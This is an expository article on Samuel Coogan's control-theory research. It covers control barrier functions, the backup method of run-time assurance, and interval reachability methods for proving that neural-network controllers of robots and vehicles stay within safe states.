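# Samuel Coogan's work on control barrier functions and safety guarantees for learned controllers

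## Control barrier functions and the 2019 tutorial

Samuel Coogan is a control theorist and associate professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He joined in 2017, after a doctorate at Berkeley and two years on the faculty of UCLA. He describes his research as developing scalable tools to verify, control and assure the safety of robots and other computer-run physical systems, with an emphasis on transport.

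A basic problem in automatic control is keeping a machine out of dangerous states. A car must not approach the car ahead too fast for its brakes to prevent a collision, and a balancing robot must not tip past the angle from which its motors can recover. Controllers that do a job well, such as holding a set speed, often come with no proof that they respect such limits. A control barrier function supplies that proof separately, by turning the safety limit into an inequality that the control input must satisfy at every moment. A small program can then enforce the inequality on any controller. *Control Barrier Functions*, a 2019 tutorial by Ames, Coogan and colleagues, is a widely cited introduction to the method.

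The *state* x of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment; for a car these might be position, heading and speed. The *input* u is what the controller chooses, such as a motor voltage. The theory deals with *control-affine* systems, whose rate of change has the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here f(x) is the motion when the input is zero, and g(x) gives the effect of each unit of input. Both may be strongly nonlinear in x, but u enters linearly, so the computations below are fast.

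A function h assigns a number to every state, and the *safe set* C consists of the states where h(x) is zero or positive. C is *forward invariant* if a system that starts in C never leaves it. Control theorists call a system safe when C is forward invariant, so a proof of safety rules out real danger only to the extent that C excludes the states that are actually dangerous.

### From Nagumo's condition to the modern definition

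In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo established when a system without an input, dx/dt = f(x), keeps the set where h(x) ≥ 0 forward invariant. It does so exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0, provided that the gradient of h (the vector of its partial derivatives) does not vanish on the boundary. Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019), in *Characterizing Safety*, illustrate the need for the gradient condition with the system dx/dt = −1 and the function h = x³, for which the safe set is x ≥ 0. Along the motion dh/dt = −3x², which is zero at x = 0, so the boundary test is satisfied even though the system passes through zero and leaves the safe set.

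Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates in 2004 to verify hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. A certificate is a function B that is zero or negative on the starting states, positive on the unsafe ones, and never increasing along the motion. With B = −h, the last condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0 again. In 2007, Wieland and Allgöwer extended the idea to systems with a control input, requiring that some input achieve dh/dt ≥ 0, and introduced the name "control barrier function". This requirement is too strong when imposed throughout the safe set, because if h can never fall, the system can never move closer to the boundary, even when it is far from it.

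Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada removed this restriction in a 2014 paper on adaptive cruise control. Their first version used a function that grows to infinity at the boundary. With Xiangru Xu, they then developed the form now in general use, which uses h directly and so is still defined outside the safe set. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016; journal publication 2017) presents this form, with cruise control and lane keeping as examples. Jean-Pierre Aubin's earlier work on viability theory contained a special case of this form, dh/dt ≥ −h.

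The definition runs as follows. Let α be a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Then h is a *control barrier function* if, for some such α and at every state x considered, some allowed input u gives

dh/dt = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

The term L_f h is the gradient of h multiplied by f, and it gives the rate at which h changes through the system's own motion. L_g h is the gradient multiplied by g, and it gives the influence of the input. Far inside the safe set, h is large and is allowed to fall quickly. The allowed rate shrinks as the state approaches the boundary, where the inequality becomes Nagumo's.

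The main theorem of the 2017 paper is that a controller makes C forward invariant if its inputs satisfy this inequality at every state and it is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that, locally, its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state. By a comparison argument, h can fall no faster along the motion than the solution of dw/dt = −α(w), and a solution that starts at or above zero never goes below it. The theorem also covers states outside C, where h is negative and −α(h) is positive, so h has to rise and the system heads back towards the safe set. The tutorial stresses that this is useful in practice because noise and modelling errors may push a real machine out of the safe set. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, analysed the effect of errors in the dynamics. The tutorial also corrects an omission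 in the 2017 paper, which did not list a nonvanishing gradient among its assumptions even though its proof needs one to apply Nagumo's theorem.

The converse holds when C is compact (closed and bounded) and the gradient of h does not vanish on its boundary. If some controller keeps such a set forward invariant, then h is a control barrier function on C. The inequality therefore rules out no such set that a controller could keep safe. However, the result only guarantees that a suitable α exists. An engineer who fixes α in advance may well pick one that is stricter than the machine requires, or one that no allowed input can satisfy.

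### The quadratic program and a worked example

Suppose that an existing controller proposes the input k(x), with no assurance of safety. The safety filter replaces it by the nearest input that satisfies the inequality:

minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² over u, subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, for which fast solvers exist. If k(x) already satisfies the constraint, the solution is k(x) itself. When the input has no limits, the solution has an explicit formula. The margin by which k(x) meets the constraint is s = L_f h + L_g h k + α(h), and if s is negative, the solution is k(x) − s(L_g h)ᵀ/‖L_g h‖².

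Take a robot that moves along a line at whatever speed u it receives as a command, with a wall at 10 m. Then dx/dt = u. Let h = 10 − x, the distance left, so that dh/dt = −u, and choose α(h) = 0.5h. The constraint −u ≥ −0.5(10 − x) is a speed limit:

u ≤ 0.5(10 − x).

At x = 6 the limit is 2 m/s, so the filter reduces a 5 m/s command to 2 m/s. A 1 m/s command passes unchanged until x = 8, where the limit falls to 1 m/s. If the controller keeps commanding 5 m/s from x = 6, the robot travels at the limit, dh/dt equals −0.5h, and the distance to the wall decays as h = 4e^(−0.5t). The robot is 2.43 m from the wall after one second, 1.47 m after two seconds, and less than 3 cm after ten seconds, but it never reaches the wall.

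The choice of α determines when the robot starts to slow. With α(h) = 2h, the limit at x = 6 would be 8 m/s, and a robot travelling at 5 m/s would not slow until it was 2.5 m from the wall. It would then have to decelerate at 10 m/s², about the acceleration of gravity. This is possible in a model where speed can change instantly, but a real motor might not be able to do it. Under the 2007 condition, dh/dt ≥ 0, the limit would be zero everywhere and the robot could not advance.

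The invariance theorem requires a Lipschitz controller, but the solution of an optimisation problem can jump. Xu, Tabuada and their co-authors therefore also gave conditions under which the program's solution is Lipschitz. Their version of the program includes a second constraint, taken from a control Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from its goal and which some input can always decrease. When the two constraints conflict, the program relaxes the Lyapunov constraint, at a penalty, and keeps the safety constraint intact. In the wall example, the robot would stop short of a target beyond the wall.

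### What the tutorial contributed

Ames and colleagues presented the tutorial at the European Control Conference in Naples in June 2019. It is a survey, and its central theorems come from earlier papers. It added a single framework that develops safety alongside the older theory of stability, then extends the safety theory to cases that arise in robotics. One such case is limited inputs, for which the tutorial derives a smaller safe set from a known evasive manoeuvre.

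One of those extensions deals with constraints that the input affects only through higher derivatives. Most robots have motors that set forces, while the safety limit concerns positions. Suppose that the robot facing the wall receives an acceleration u instead of a speed. Then dh/dt = −v, where v is the current speed, and u does not appear in it; only the second derivative, −u, contains the input. *Exponential barrier functions*, which Nguyen and Sreenath introduced in 2016, handle this by stacking conditions. Choose positive numbers p₁ and p₂, define ν = dh/dt + p₁h, and require dν/dt ≥ −p₂ν. As long as ν stays at or above zero, h does too. For the robot the requirement works out as

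u ≤ p₁p₂h − (p₁ + p₂)v.

With p₁ = p₂ = 1, a robot at x = 6 with a speed of 3 m/s must brake at 2 m/s² or more. The method also requires ν to be at least zero at the start, which limits the robot's starting speed here to p₁h, or 4 m/s. A robot that starts there at 5 m/s needs p₁ to be at least 1.25 and must brake harder.

The tutorial includes demonstrations in simulation and on hardware. A simulated two-legged robot, DURUS, walks across stepping stones while two barrier functions confine its swinging foot to the space between two circles. Small wheeled robots stay in their lane behind a leader. On the Robotarium, a remotely accessible testbed, six robots monitor an area for longer than one charge of their simulated batteries lasts, avoiding two moving obstacles and returning to chargers before the batteries run out.

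The Segway experiment best shows what it takes to apply the theorem to a machine. Gurriet, Singletary and colleagues had published it in 2018 as the first experimental test of barrier functions on a robot that falls over when its motors stop. The state consists of forward speed, tilt and tilt rate. The tilt must stay within π/12 rad (15 degrees) of upright, the tilt rate within 2π rad/s and the speed within 5 m/s, and the motors accept at most 15 V in either direction. The obvious barrier functions, one for each tilt limit, are π/12 − φ and π/12 + φ, where φ is the tilt, but they may not keep the robot within those limits. Both are positive when the robot is at 14 degrees and tipping fast, yet 15 V may not be enough to stop it from passing 15 degrees.

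The experimenters therefore computed the safe set numerically with the Hamilton-Jacobi method, which finds the states from which some permitted input can keep the system within all its limits. They used a grid of 75 × 75 × 75 points and fitted a polynomial to the result to give the filter a formula for h and its gradient. The quadratic program ran on a small onboard computer, a BeagleBone Black, in 0.4 ms on average. In one test, the desired tilt swung back and forth beyond the π/12 limit, and the robot stayed within the limit only with the filter on. In another, someone kicked the robot, which stayed upright with the filter and fell without it.

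The polynomial weakens the formal guarantee. The theorem applies to a function that satisfies the inequality at every state considered, but the fitted polynomial only approximates the set for which the computation established this. Wherever the polynomial is positive outside the computed set, the filter may allow a state from which 15 V cannot keep the robot safe. The tutorial gives no bound on the fitting error. The trials are good evidence that the filter worked on this robot under these disturbances, but they don't establish invariance. The grid also grows quickly with the number of state variables, and a system with six would need about 178 billion points at the same resolution.

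Coogan is one of the tutorial's six co-authors, listed alphabetically as Ames, Coogan, Egerstedt, Notomista, Sreenath and Tabuada. The paper does not state who wrote which part. Ames, Xu, Grizzle and Tabuada developed the definition, the invariance theorem and its converse. Coogan also did not co-write the papers that introduced exponential barrier functions or the Segway filter.

The tutorial is nonetheless by far his most cited work. In February 2024, the citation index Exaly (*List of Publications by Year*, 2024) listed 650 citations for it and 79 for his next most cited paper. Exaly's list for Ames showed 985 for the 2017 paper and 477 for the 2014 paper. By June 2026, UPDF, a website that collects records of papers, showed 2,148 for the tutorial. The two services may count differently, so the difference is only a rough measure of growth.

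### Coogan's barrier papers of 2018 to 2021

Coogan's own contribution is easier to identify in work that addresses limits of the basic theory. One limit is that the theory deals with avoiding harm, and a robot usually has to do more than that. In *Control of Mobile Robots Using Barrier Functions Under Temporal Logic Specifications*, Srinivasan and Coogan (2019) start from instructions in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "visit A, then B, and never enter C". Their method, which follows a 2018 conference paper on teams of robots, automatically translates a large class of such instructions into a sequence of barrier-function quadratic programs. A program with several barriers can have no solution, so they also combine and rank the constraints. They prove that the resulting motion fulfils the instruction, and they tested the method on robots.

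Random noise is a harder obstacle. If shocks can be arbitrarily large, no controller can keep a bounded set forward invariant with certainty, and the useful quantity is the probability of leaving it within a given time. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, bound that probability with a function B that is nowhere negative, at least 1 on the unsafe states and at most γ < 1 on the starting states. The expected rate of change of B must not exceed −αB + β, where α and β are now constants. With α = 0 the probability of failure within time T is at most γ + βT. With α positive and at least as large as β, the bound improves to

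1 − (1 − γ)e^(−βT).

For γ = 0.1, β = 0.05 and T = 2, these come to 0.200 and 0.186. The theorem follows directly from results that Harold Kushner published in 1967, as the paper acknowledges. The paper contributes two computational methods. The first searches for a polynomial B using sum-of-squares programming, which proves a polynomial nonnegative by writing it as a sum of squares. The second finds a controller that meets a chosen failure probability.

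In one nonlinear example, the bound without control was 0.912, and the procedure found a quadratic controller that reduced it to 0.10. The bounds can be loose. For a population model over two time steps, Santoyo and colleagues obtained a bound of 0.069, while simulation gave 0.006. At a higher noise level, the bound was 0.574 and simulation gave 0.118. These bounds overestimate the risk rather than understate it, but a designer who relies on them may use more control effort than the system needs.

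The paper with Konda and Ames is the most theoretical of the three. It identifies the weakest inequality of the form dh/dt ≥ −μ(h), imposed over the whole domain, that still guarantees invariance. The function μ need not be increasing. It is enough that μ is continuous and that the lowest solution of dw/dt = −μ(w) starting from w = 0 never becomes negative; if μ is Lipschitz, this reduces to μ(0) ≤ 0. The usual increasing α always satisfies this condition. Because the proof compares solutions directly instead of using Nagumo's theorem, it needs no condition on the gradient. The theory also covers sets without an interior, such as a single point or a closed orbit. In the example h = x³, the inequality requires at least μ(w) = 3w^(2/3), whose lowest solution, −t³, is negative, so the set correctly fails the test.

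The wider class can prove invariance where no increasing α works, but it loses the return to the safe set that an increasing α enforces. For example, if dx/dt = x and h = x, the set x ≥ 0 is invariant. No increasing α can prove this, because h keeps falling when x < 0, but μ(w) = −w can. A system that starts below zero, or that an error pushes there, moves ever further from the safe set.

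## Barrier functions combined with reachable sets, 2019 to 2026

Nearly every machine has limited inputs, so some of the states that its engineers want to allow make danger unavoidable, as with the Segway. For example, a car 2 m from a wall may already be moving too fast for its brakes to prevent a crash. Since the tutorial, Coogan has worked with several groups on filters that exclude such states by predicting the machine's motion while it runs, without the grid used for the Segway.

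### A barrier function from an evading manoeuvre

For systems with limited inputs, Ames and colleagues present a construction that they take from earlier work. It starts from a fixed manoeuvre that respects the limits, such as full braking or a swerve. Let ρ(x) be the safety margin in state x, and let φ(τ, x) be the state that the machine reaches by following the manoeuvre for a time τ from x. Then h is the worst margin along the way:

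h(x) = the minimum of ρ(φ(τ, x)) over all τ ≥ 0.

A car can brake at up to 1 m/s², and its margin is its distance d from a wall. At speed v, it travels v²/2 before full braking stops it, so the margin left is h = d − v²/2. At 2 m from the wall, a speed of 1.5 m/s gives h = 0.875, so the car can stop with 0.875 m to spare. A speed of 2.5 m/s gives h = −1.125, so the car cannot stop before the wall.

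Under mild conditions, this h is a control barrier function, its safe set lies inside the allowed set, and the manoeuvre satisfies the barrier condition everywhere in the safe set. The last property matters most in practice because it ensures that the quadratic program always has a solution within the input limits. For the car with α(h) = h, the condition on the acceleration is u ≤ h/v − 1, which never requires more than full braking when h ≥ 0. Exponential barrier functions don't guarantee this. With p₁ = p₂ = 1, a car 2 m from the wall and moving at 1.9 m/s would have to brake at 1.8 m/s², which it cannot do, even though full braking would stop it about 0.2 m short of the wall.

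Few systems have a formula for h as simple as the car's. Without a simple formula, the filter must simulate the manoeuvre from the current state, and again from nearby states to obtain the gradient. Ames and colleagues warn that this takes more computation as the number of state variables grows. They also describe using sum-of-squares programming to search for a polynomial h. The search multiplies unknowns by one another, so the solver must hold some fixed while it finds the rest, then swap.

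### The backup method

A simulation has to end, while h covers all future time. Gurriet, Mote, Ames and Feron resolved this in 2018 with the backup method, which they later extended with Singletary and Nilsson; Coogan was not an author. They pair the manoeuvre, now called a *backup controller*, with a region that they have already proved the controller never lets the system leave. A state counts as safe if the predicted path under the backup controller stays in the allowed set for a time T and ends in this region, where the earlier proof takes over. The region can be small and easy to find, such as an ellipsoid around a resting point, because the prediction also identifies safe states outside it.

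The filter need not actually run the backup controller. It only has to choose inputs that keep the escape available, which leads to the constraint

∇ρ(φ) Φ (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(ρ(φ)).

Here φ is the predicted state at time τ, and Φ is the matrix of its sensitivities to the current state. The input still enters linearly, so the filter remains a quadratic program, with one constraint for each sampled time along the path and one for reaching the backup region. A small margin covers the gaps between samples.

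Aerospace engineers call such filters run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a survey that Coogan co-wrote, distinguishes filters that enforce a safe set computed in advance from those that predict a backup path online. Its running example of online prediction is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for aircraft. This system uses a Simplex design, which switches entirely to the backup controller when the prediction fails. A barrier-function filter would instead adjust the proposed input as little as possible.

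### From one path to a box

The backup method assumes a perfect model, so its single predicted path may be wrong in wind or on a slippery road. *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances* (Abate and Coogan, 2020) adds an unknown but bounded disturbance w to the dynamics. The prediction then becomes a *reachable set*, which contains every state the system could be in at a given time, and the whole set must end up in the backup region. Exact reachable sets take too long to compute during operation, so Abate and Coogan enclose them in boxes, with one interval for each state variable.

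They obtain the box from *mixed monotonicity*, the splitting of the dynamics into increasing and decreasing parts. Suppose that gusts change the braking car's acceleration by up to 0.1 m/s². The speed rises with the gust, and the distance shrinks faster when the speed is higher, so the lowest possible distance goes with the highest possible speed. Four equations track the ends of both intervals:

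- lowest distance: rate = −(highest speed)
- highest distance: rate = −(lowest speed)
- lowest speed: rate = −1.1
- highest speed: rate = −0.9

A car that starts 2 m from the wall at 1.5 m/s and brakes for one second ends up 0.95 to 1.05 m away, moving at 0.4 to 0.6 m/s. The box formed by these ranges includes combinations that cannot occur, such as 0.95 m with 0.4 m/s, because the car ends up closest to the wall when it brakes least. These extra states can make the filter more cautious than necessary, but not unsafe.

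In general, the method needs a *decomposition function*, which takes two copies of the state and the disturbance as inputs. The function must match the true dynamics when the copies are equal. It must not decrease as the first copy rises (a variable's effect on its own rate is exempt) or increase as the second copy rises. The two copies together form the *embedding system*, which has twice as many variables as the original and no uncertainty. A single simulation of it gives the lower and upper corners of the box at every moment. Enciso, Smith and Sontag pioneered a similar approach, and Coogan and Arcak had applied mixed monotonicity to traffic networks. Abate, Dutreix and Coogan proved that every system in the class they considered has a decomposition function, but finding a usable formula for it generally requires knowledge of the particular system.

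The backup region is the set of states where a function b(x) is zero or positive. At each instant, the filter simulates the embedding system under the backup controller, from the current state up to the horizon T, and finds the lowest value of b in the box at each simulated time. Abate and Coogan require b to be concave, so this lowest value occurs at a corner and the filter needs to check only the box's 2ⁿ corners, where n is the number of state variables. Ψ(x) is the largest of these lowest values over the horizon. If Ψ(x) ≥ 0, the whole box is inside the backup region at some time up to T, so the backup controller will bring the system there regardless of the disturbance.

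Ψ could serve as a barrier function, except that its slope jumps when a different corner becomes the lowest. Abate and Coogan therefore replace the minimum over corners z by

−(1/p) log Σ exp(−p b(z)),

which is smooth and lies below the true minimum by at most (n/p) log 2. With the values in their example, n = 5 and p = 1000, the gap is at most 0.0035. The quadratic program then imposes the barrier condition for the smoothed Ψ at every corner of the disturbance's own range.

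Near the edge of the safe set, the smoothed Ψ may decrease even under the backup controller, so the program may have no solution. The filter then applies the backup controller. This is safe because the smoothed test is stricter than the exact one. The published program does not limit u, but the safety argument would still hold if it did, because the filter could switch to a backup controller that respects the limit.

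The test checks only that the system reaches the backup controller's region within time T, not that it stays safe on the way. The method therefore assumes that every state from which the backup controller is certain to reach this region within T is safe, and an engineer has to verify this assumption in advance.

Abate and Coogan tested the filter on three simulated vehicles in a line, with three speeds and two spacings as the state. A disturbance of up to 0.1 acted on each vehicle, and neither spacing was allowed to reach 8 in either direction. The model does not include collisions, so the vehicles may pass through one another. The backup controller pulled neighbours together like springs whose force levels off at 2, and the horizon was T = 1 s. In a 4 s run, the filter let the vehicles leave the backup region but kept them where the backup controller could return them within a second.

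It did not run in real time. Each solve took 0.54 s on average, against a time step of 0.01 s, so 4 s of motion took about 3.6 minutes to solve. Some of that time was probably overhead from CVX, a general-purpose optimisation tool for MATLAB. The number of corners is a more lasting problem because it doubles with each added state variable. The vehicles' box has 32 corners, and a box for a drone model with 12 variables would have 4,096.

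### Making prediction fast enough

Coogan's group then worked on making these methods faster and applying them to particular vehicles. In *Publications*, Coogan lists a 2022 paper with Llanes and Abate on fast reachability for drones and a 2023 software package with Llanes that adds a safety filter to ROS, a widely used robot software framework. A 2023 paper with Abate, Mote and others applies run-time assurance to spacecraft attitude control under uncertainty.

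Researchers in trajectory planning had faced the same problem. *Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design* (2018) describes Reachability-based Trajectory Design, which applies reachability analysis to a continuous family of candidate trajectories and requires every plan to include a fail-safe manoeuvre. This manoeuvre serves the same purpose as a backup controller, but the guarantee covers a whole planned trajectory, whereas a filter corrects one input at a time. A 2017 version was safe but too slow for real-time planning and limited to simple vehicle models. The 2018 version plans in real time with more detailed models.

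In 2026 there is still a trade-off between predicting during operation and computing a safe region in advance. Prediction is less restrictive because it uses the machine's actual situation, but it demands a lot of a small computer. A precomputed region takes little computation to check but has to allow for every situation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), by another group, combines the two by analysing the controller beforehand and assembling a safe region for the current situation during operation. The added computation averages 0.028 ms in a control period of 50 ms, but a guarantee depends on the worst case, which was 4.13 ms, almost 150 times the average.

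### Balls around the undisturbed path

A simpler way to allow for disturbances is to predict the undisturbed path and surround it with balls large enough to contain the true one. This is the approach of van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*. It needs no decomposition function. If the disturbance never exceeds ξ and the dynamics under the backup controller have Lipschitz constant L, the true path after time τ lies within

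r(τ) = (ξ/L)(e^(Lτ) − 1)

of the predicted one. The filter requires the predicted path to keep a margin that covers this radius, and the final ball to fit inside the backup region. A further term allows for the disturbance's immediate effect on the current state. The filter can compute the margins in advance, and the extra term uses quantities that the standard method already calculates, so the robustness costs almost nothing in computing time. As in the 2020 filter, the program may have no solution, and the backup controller then takes over.

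Their first example is in effect the braking car again, with acceleration limited to 1 in either direction and ξ = 0.08. The Lipschitz constant is 1, and the backup region consists of the states short of the wall in which the car stands still or moves away. Braking for a time T removes T from the speed, and the final ball must still fit, so the filter can certify a speed of at most T − r(T), however far away the wall is:

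| Horizon T (s) | Ball radius r(T) | Highest certifiable speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| 2.5 | 0.89 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 1.53 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 4.29 | none |

A longer horizon helps at first because the car has more time to stop. Beyond about 2.5 s, the exponential growth of the ball outweighs the extra braking, and at 4 s the filter can't certify any car that is moving towards the wall. The formula overestimates this growth. At 3 s, a disturbance of size 0.08 can push this system at most about 0.5 from its predicted path, a third of the radius that the formula gives.

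The bound is much tighter when the backup controller draws neighbouring paths together. If the distance between paths shrinks at rate c, the dynamics are *contracting*, and the radius is (ξ/c)(1 − e^(−cτ)), which never exceeds ξ/c. With ξ = 0.08 and c = 1, the radius stays below 0.08 for any horizon. Since backup controllers often steer towards a resting point, many make the dynamics at least weakly contracting.

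Van Wijk and colleagues applied the contraction bound to a simulated spacecraft that must not rotate faster than 1 rad/s, a limit that protects its sensors. Each axis has a torque limit of 1 N m, the disturbance reaches 0.1 rad/s², and the filter uses a prediction horizon of 1.75 s with steps of 0.05 s. Under the same time-varying disturbance, the standard backup method exceeded the rotation limit several times, while the robust version stayed within it.

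The comparison is a single run, and its published numbers do not quite satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Two of the spacecraft's axes have a moment of inertia of 12 kg m², so cancelling a disturbance of 0.1 rad/s² about either of them takes 1.2 N m, which exceeds the torque limit. When the spacecraft is at the edge of the backup region and turning about one of these axes at 0.58 rad/s, no permitted torque can keep it inside the region against the worst disturbance. The comparison shows that ignoring disturbances is dangerous, but the theorem would cover this spacecraft only with a stronger motor or a smaller disturbance.

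### Estimating the disturbance and the state

A filter designed for the worst disturbance is too cautious when the actual one is mild or steady. In *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025), van Wijk, Daş and colleagues estimate the disturbance from the mismatch between the observed motion and the model. Coogan is fourth of the paper's eight authors. The method requires known bounds on the disturbance's size and rate of change. The filter predicts the backup path with the current estimate held constant, then surrounds that path with balls that account for estimation error and later changes in the disturbance.

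In the car model, the disturbance is at most 0.08 and changes by at most 0.016 per second. With an estimator gain of 2, for example, the bound on the estimation error falls from 0.08 towards 0.008. The ball at 1.25 s shrinks from 0.22 to about 0.04, whereas the 2024 method keeps it at 0.20. The new filter is therefore slightly more cautious at the start and much less cautious once the estimate has settled. In simulation it allowed higher speeds than the 2024 method and remained safe, while the standard method did not.

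The filter needs more computation because it must also track how the prediction depends on the estimate. For n state variables, it integrates n + 2n² equations instead of n + n². The paper's second example, a drone moving in a vertical plane, has six state variables, so the filter integrates 78 equations instead of 42. In the simulation, the drone loses contact with its operator and receives no thrust command, but the filter keeps it from hitting the ground despite a sideways disturbance of 1 m/s² and a varying vertical disturbance.

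All these methods assume that the controller knows the state exactly. In practice it has an estimate from noisy sensors, so the prediction starts from the wrong state, and the backup controller would also react to the estimate. Van Wijk, Molnar, Coogan and three others (2026) address both effects in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*. They assume an estimator whose error has a known bound, and place balls around the path predicted from the estimate. If that path passes the test with enough margin, the true state is safe, and a permitted input that keeps it safe always exists.

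They offer two ways to size the balls. The simpler way ignores corrections from future measurements and multiplies the current error bound by a factor that grows exponentially along the path. For the car model, an initial error of 0.2 could grow to about 1.5 over the 2 s horizon, which is large compared with the position's allowed range of −2 to 2. The simulation uses a different bound. The other way accounts for those corrections and works best when the backup dynamics are contracting.

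The evidence again comes from simulations of the car model and a rotating spacecraft. The spacecraft exceeded its speed limit under the standard method because of the estimation error, but not under the new filter. The car simulation omits the constraint term for how the margin changes as the estimate moves, so it does not test the theorem exactly as stated. Van Wijk and colleagues deliberately exclude disturbances from the 2026 analysis, while the 2025 method requires an exactly known state. Neither set of assumptions holds for a drone flying in wind with a noisy position sensor.

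## Proving a neural network controller safe, 2022 to 2026

A safety filter has to check every command while the machine runs. Coogan has also developed an alternative, mainly with Saber Jafarpour and Akash Harapanahalli. They analyse a trained network together with the machine it controls and try to prove, before the machine runs, that the combination is safe without a filter. Such a proof adds no computation during operation, but it holds only for that network, so an engineer who retrains the network needs a new proof.

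Coogan's work on neural network controllers followed research on networks in isolation. In 2022 he published three papers with Jafarpour, Davydov, Abate and Bullo on implicit neural networks, which compute their output by solving an equation instead of passing the input through a fixed sequence of layers. The papers are about robustness, meaning how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. A network inside a control loop is harder to analyse because its output changes the state, which becomes its next input. An overestimate at one step therefore enlarges the overestimate at the next.

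### Bounding the network and the system together

*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) starts with a network verifier, a program that bounds a network's outputs over a box of inputs. It uses the verifier CROWN (Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which encloses each neuron's activation function between two straight lines over the range of inputs the neuron can receive. For a neuron that outputs max(0, z), with z between −1 and 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2. CROWN then combines the lines from all the layers into two linear functions of the state, one above the network's output and one below it. These functions are closer together when the box is smaller.

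The two functions then replace the control input in the embedding system. A single trajectory of that system gives the corners of a box around the reachable set of the machine under the network's control. If the box never contains an unsafe state, the machine is safe for the simulated time.

Jafarpour and colleagues tested the method on a simple vehicle model avoiding obstacles and a linear model of a quadrotor drone. On the drone model, it matched the best existing verifier for linear systems in discrete time, although it handles nonlinear systems in continuous time as well.

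Bounding the network and the machine with separate tools and adding the results would be simpler, but the total can be far too large. For example, in a system with dx₁/dt = x₂ + u and a controller u = −x₁ − x₂, the controller cancels x₂, so at x₁ = 1 the rate is exactly −1. If x₂ lies between −1 and 1, the separate bounds are at most 1 for x₂ and at most 0 for u, which add up to an upper bound of 1 on the rate. This total is too large because the separate bounds do not account for the same x₂ appearing in both terms.

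Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, avoid this by combining coefficients before inserting any intervals. The coefficient of the state is then J_x + J_u C, where J_x and J_u bound the machine's sensitivity to the state and the input, and C is the slope of CROWN's linear functions. In the example, the coefficient of x₂ is 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, which restores the exact rate of −1.

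### The test for an invariant box

A reachable set covers a limited time, whereas a forward invariant set keeps the system safe indefinitely. Harapanahalli and colleagues prove that a box is forward invariant if, on every face, the worst-case motion points inward or along the face. This is Nagumo's condition applied to a box, and a single evaluation of the embedding system checks all the faces. If the bounds are exact, a box that fails the test is not invariant, but a failure is inconclusive with the looser bounds that a verifier provides.

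Consider the system

dx/dt = x + π(x) + w,

where π is the network and the disturbance w lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Without the network, the state would run away from zero. The candidate box extends from −1 to 1. Suppose that the verifier places the network's output at x = 1 between −1.6 and −1.2. The highest possible rate there is 1 − 1.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, so the state always moves back into the box. The face at −1 is symmetric, and the box passes.

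If the verifier gives only one range for the whole box, from −1.6 to 1.6, the highest rate at x = 1 becomes 1 + 1.6 + 0.1 = 2.7. The proof then fails, even though the controller is the same.

Once a box has passed the test, the embedding system can produce smaller ones. Suppose that CROWN's two functions are −1.4x − 0.2 and −1.4x + 0.2, which agree with the range above at x = 1. The upper edge b of the box then follows db/dt = −0.4b + 0.3, so it falls from 1 to 0.78 in five seconds and approaches 0.75. Every box along the way is invariant, and any state that starts between −1 and 1 converges to the range from −0.75 to 0.75. Harapanahalli and colleagues prove this for boxes of any dimension in their main theorem.

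The method also works with imperfect sensors if their error has a known bound. The engineer gives the verifier a box enlarged by that bound. Harapanahalli and colleagues demonstrated the method on a leader-follower system with eight state variables.

### Splitting boxes where it helps

The usual objection to boxes is that they overestimate. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (2023), which presents the same three researchers' software, illustrates the problem with two ways of writing one function. If x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of (x₁ + x₂)², 0 to 4. For the expanded form x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², it gives −2 to 4, because it treats the three terms as if they varied independently. In the same example, dividing the square of inputs into a 32 × 32 grid and bounding each cell separately raises the expanded form's lower bound from −2 to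 about −0.24.

Splitting boxes takes much more computation in higher dimensions. Halving every side of a 12-dimensional box produces 4,096 pieces, so it matters which boxes the program splits and when. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023), by the same three researchers, bases the choice on an estimate of how fast each box grows or shrinks as the system moves. The algorithm works with any verifier and any interval-based reachability tool.

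In his talk *Contraction-guided safety and reachability analysis of neural network controlled systems*, at a 2023 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Coogan gave two reasons why this can be efficient. First, the program needs to call the verifier only occasionally. Second, a suitably built embedding system contracts at the same rate as the loop itself, so the box shrinks when the controller draws neighbouring paths together.

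### Training a network to pass the test

For many machines, no box can pass, however tight the bounds. If the input u is a force, then the position x₁ and speed x₂ follow dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = u. At the corner where x₁ and x₂ both equal 1, the position is still increasing and no force can change that instantly, so the state leaves the box under every controller.

Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, solve this with a polytope, a region whose flat faces can lie at any angle. In their example, they also require x₁ + x₂ to stay between −1 and 1. This cuts off the problem corner, so the speed can no longer be positive where x₁ = 1. With the controller u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, the region is invariant.

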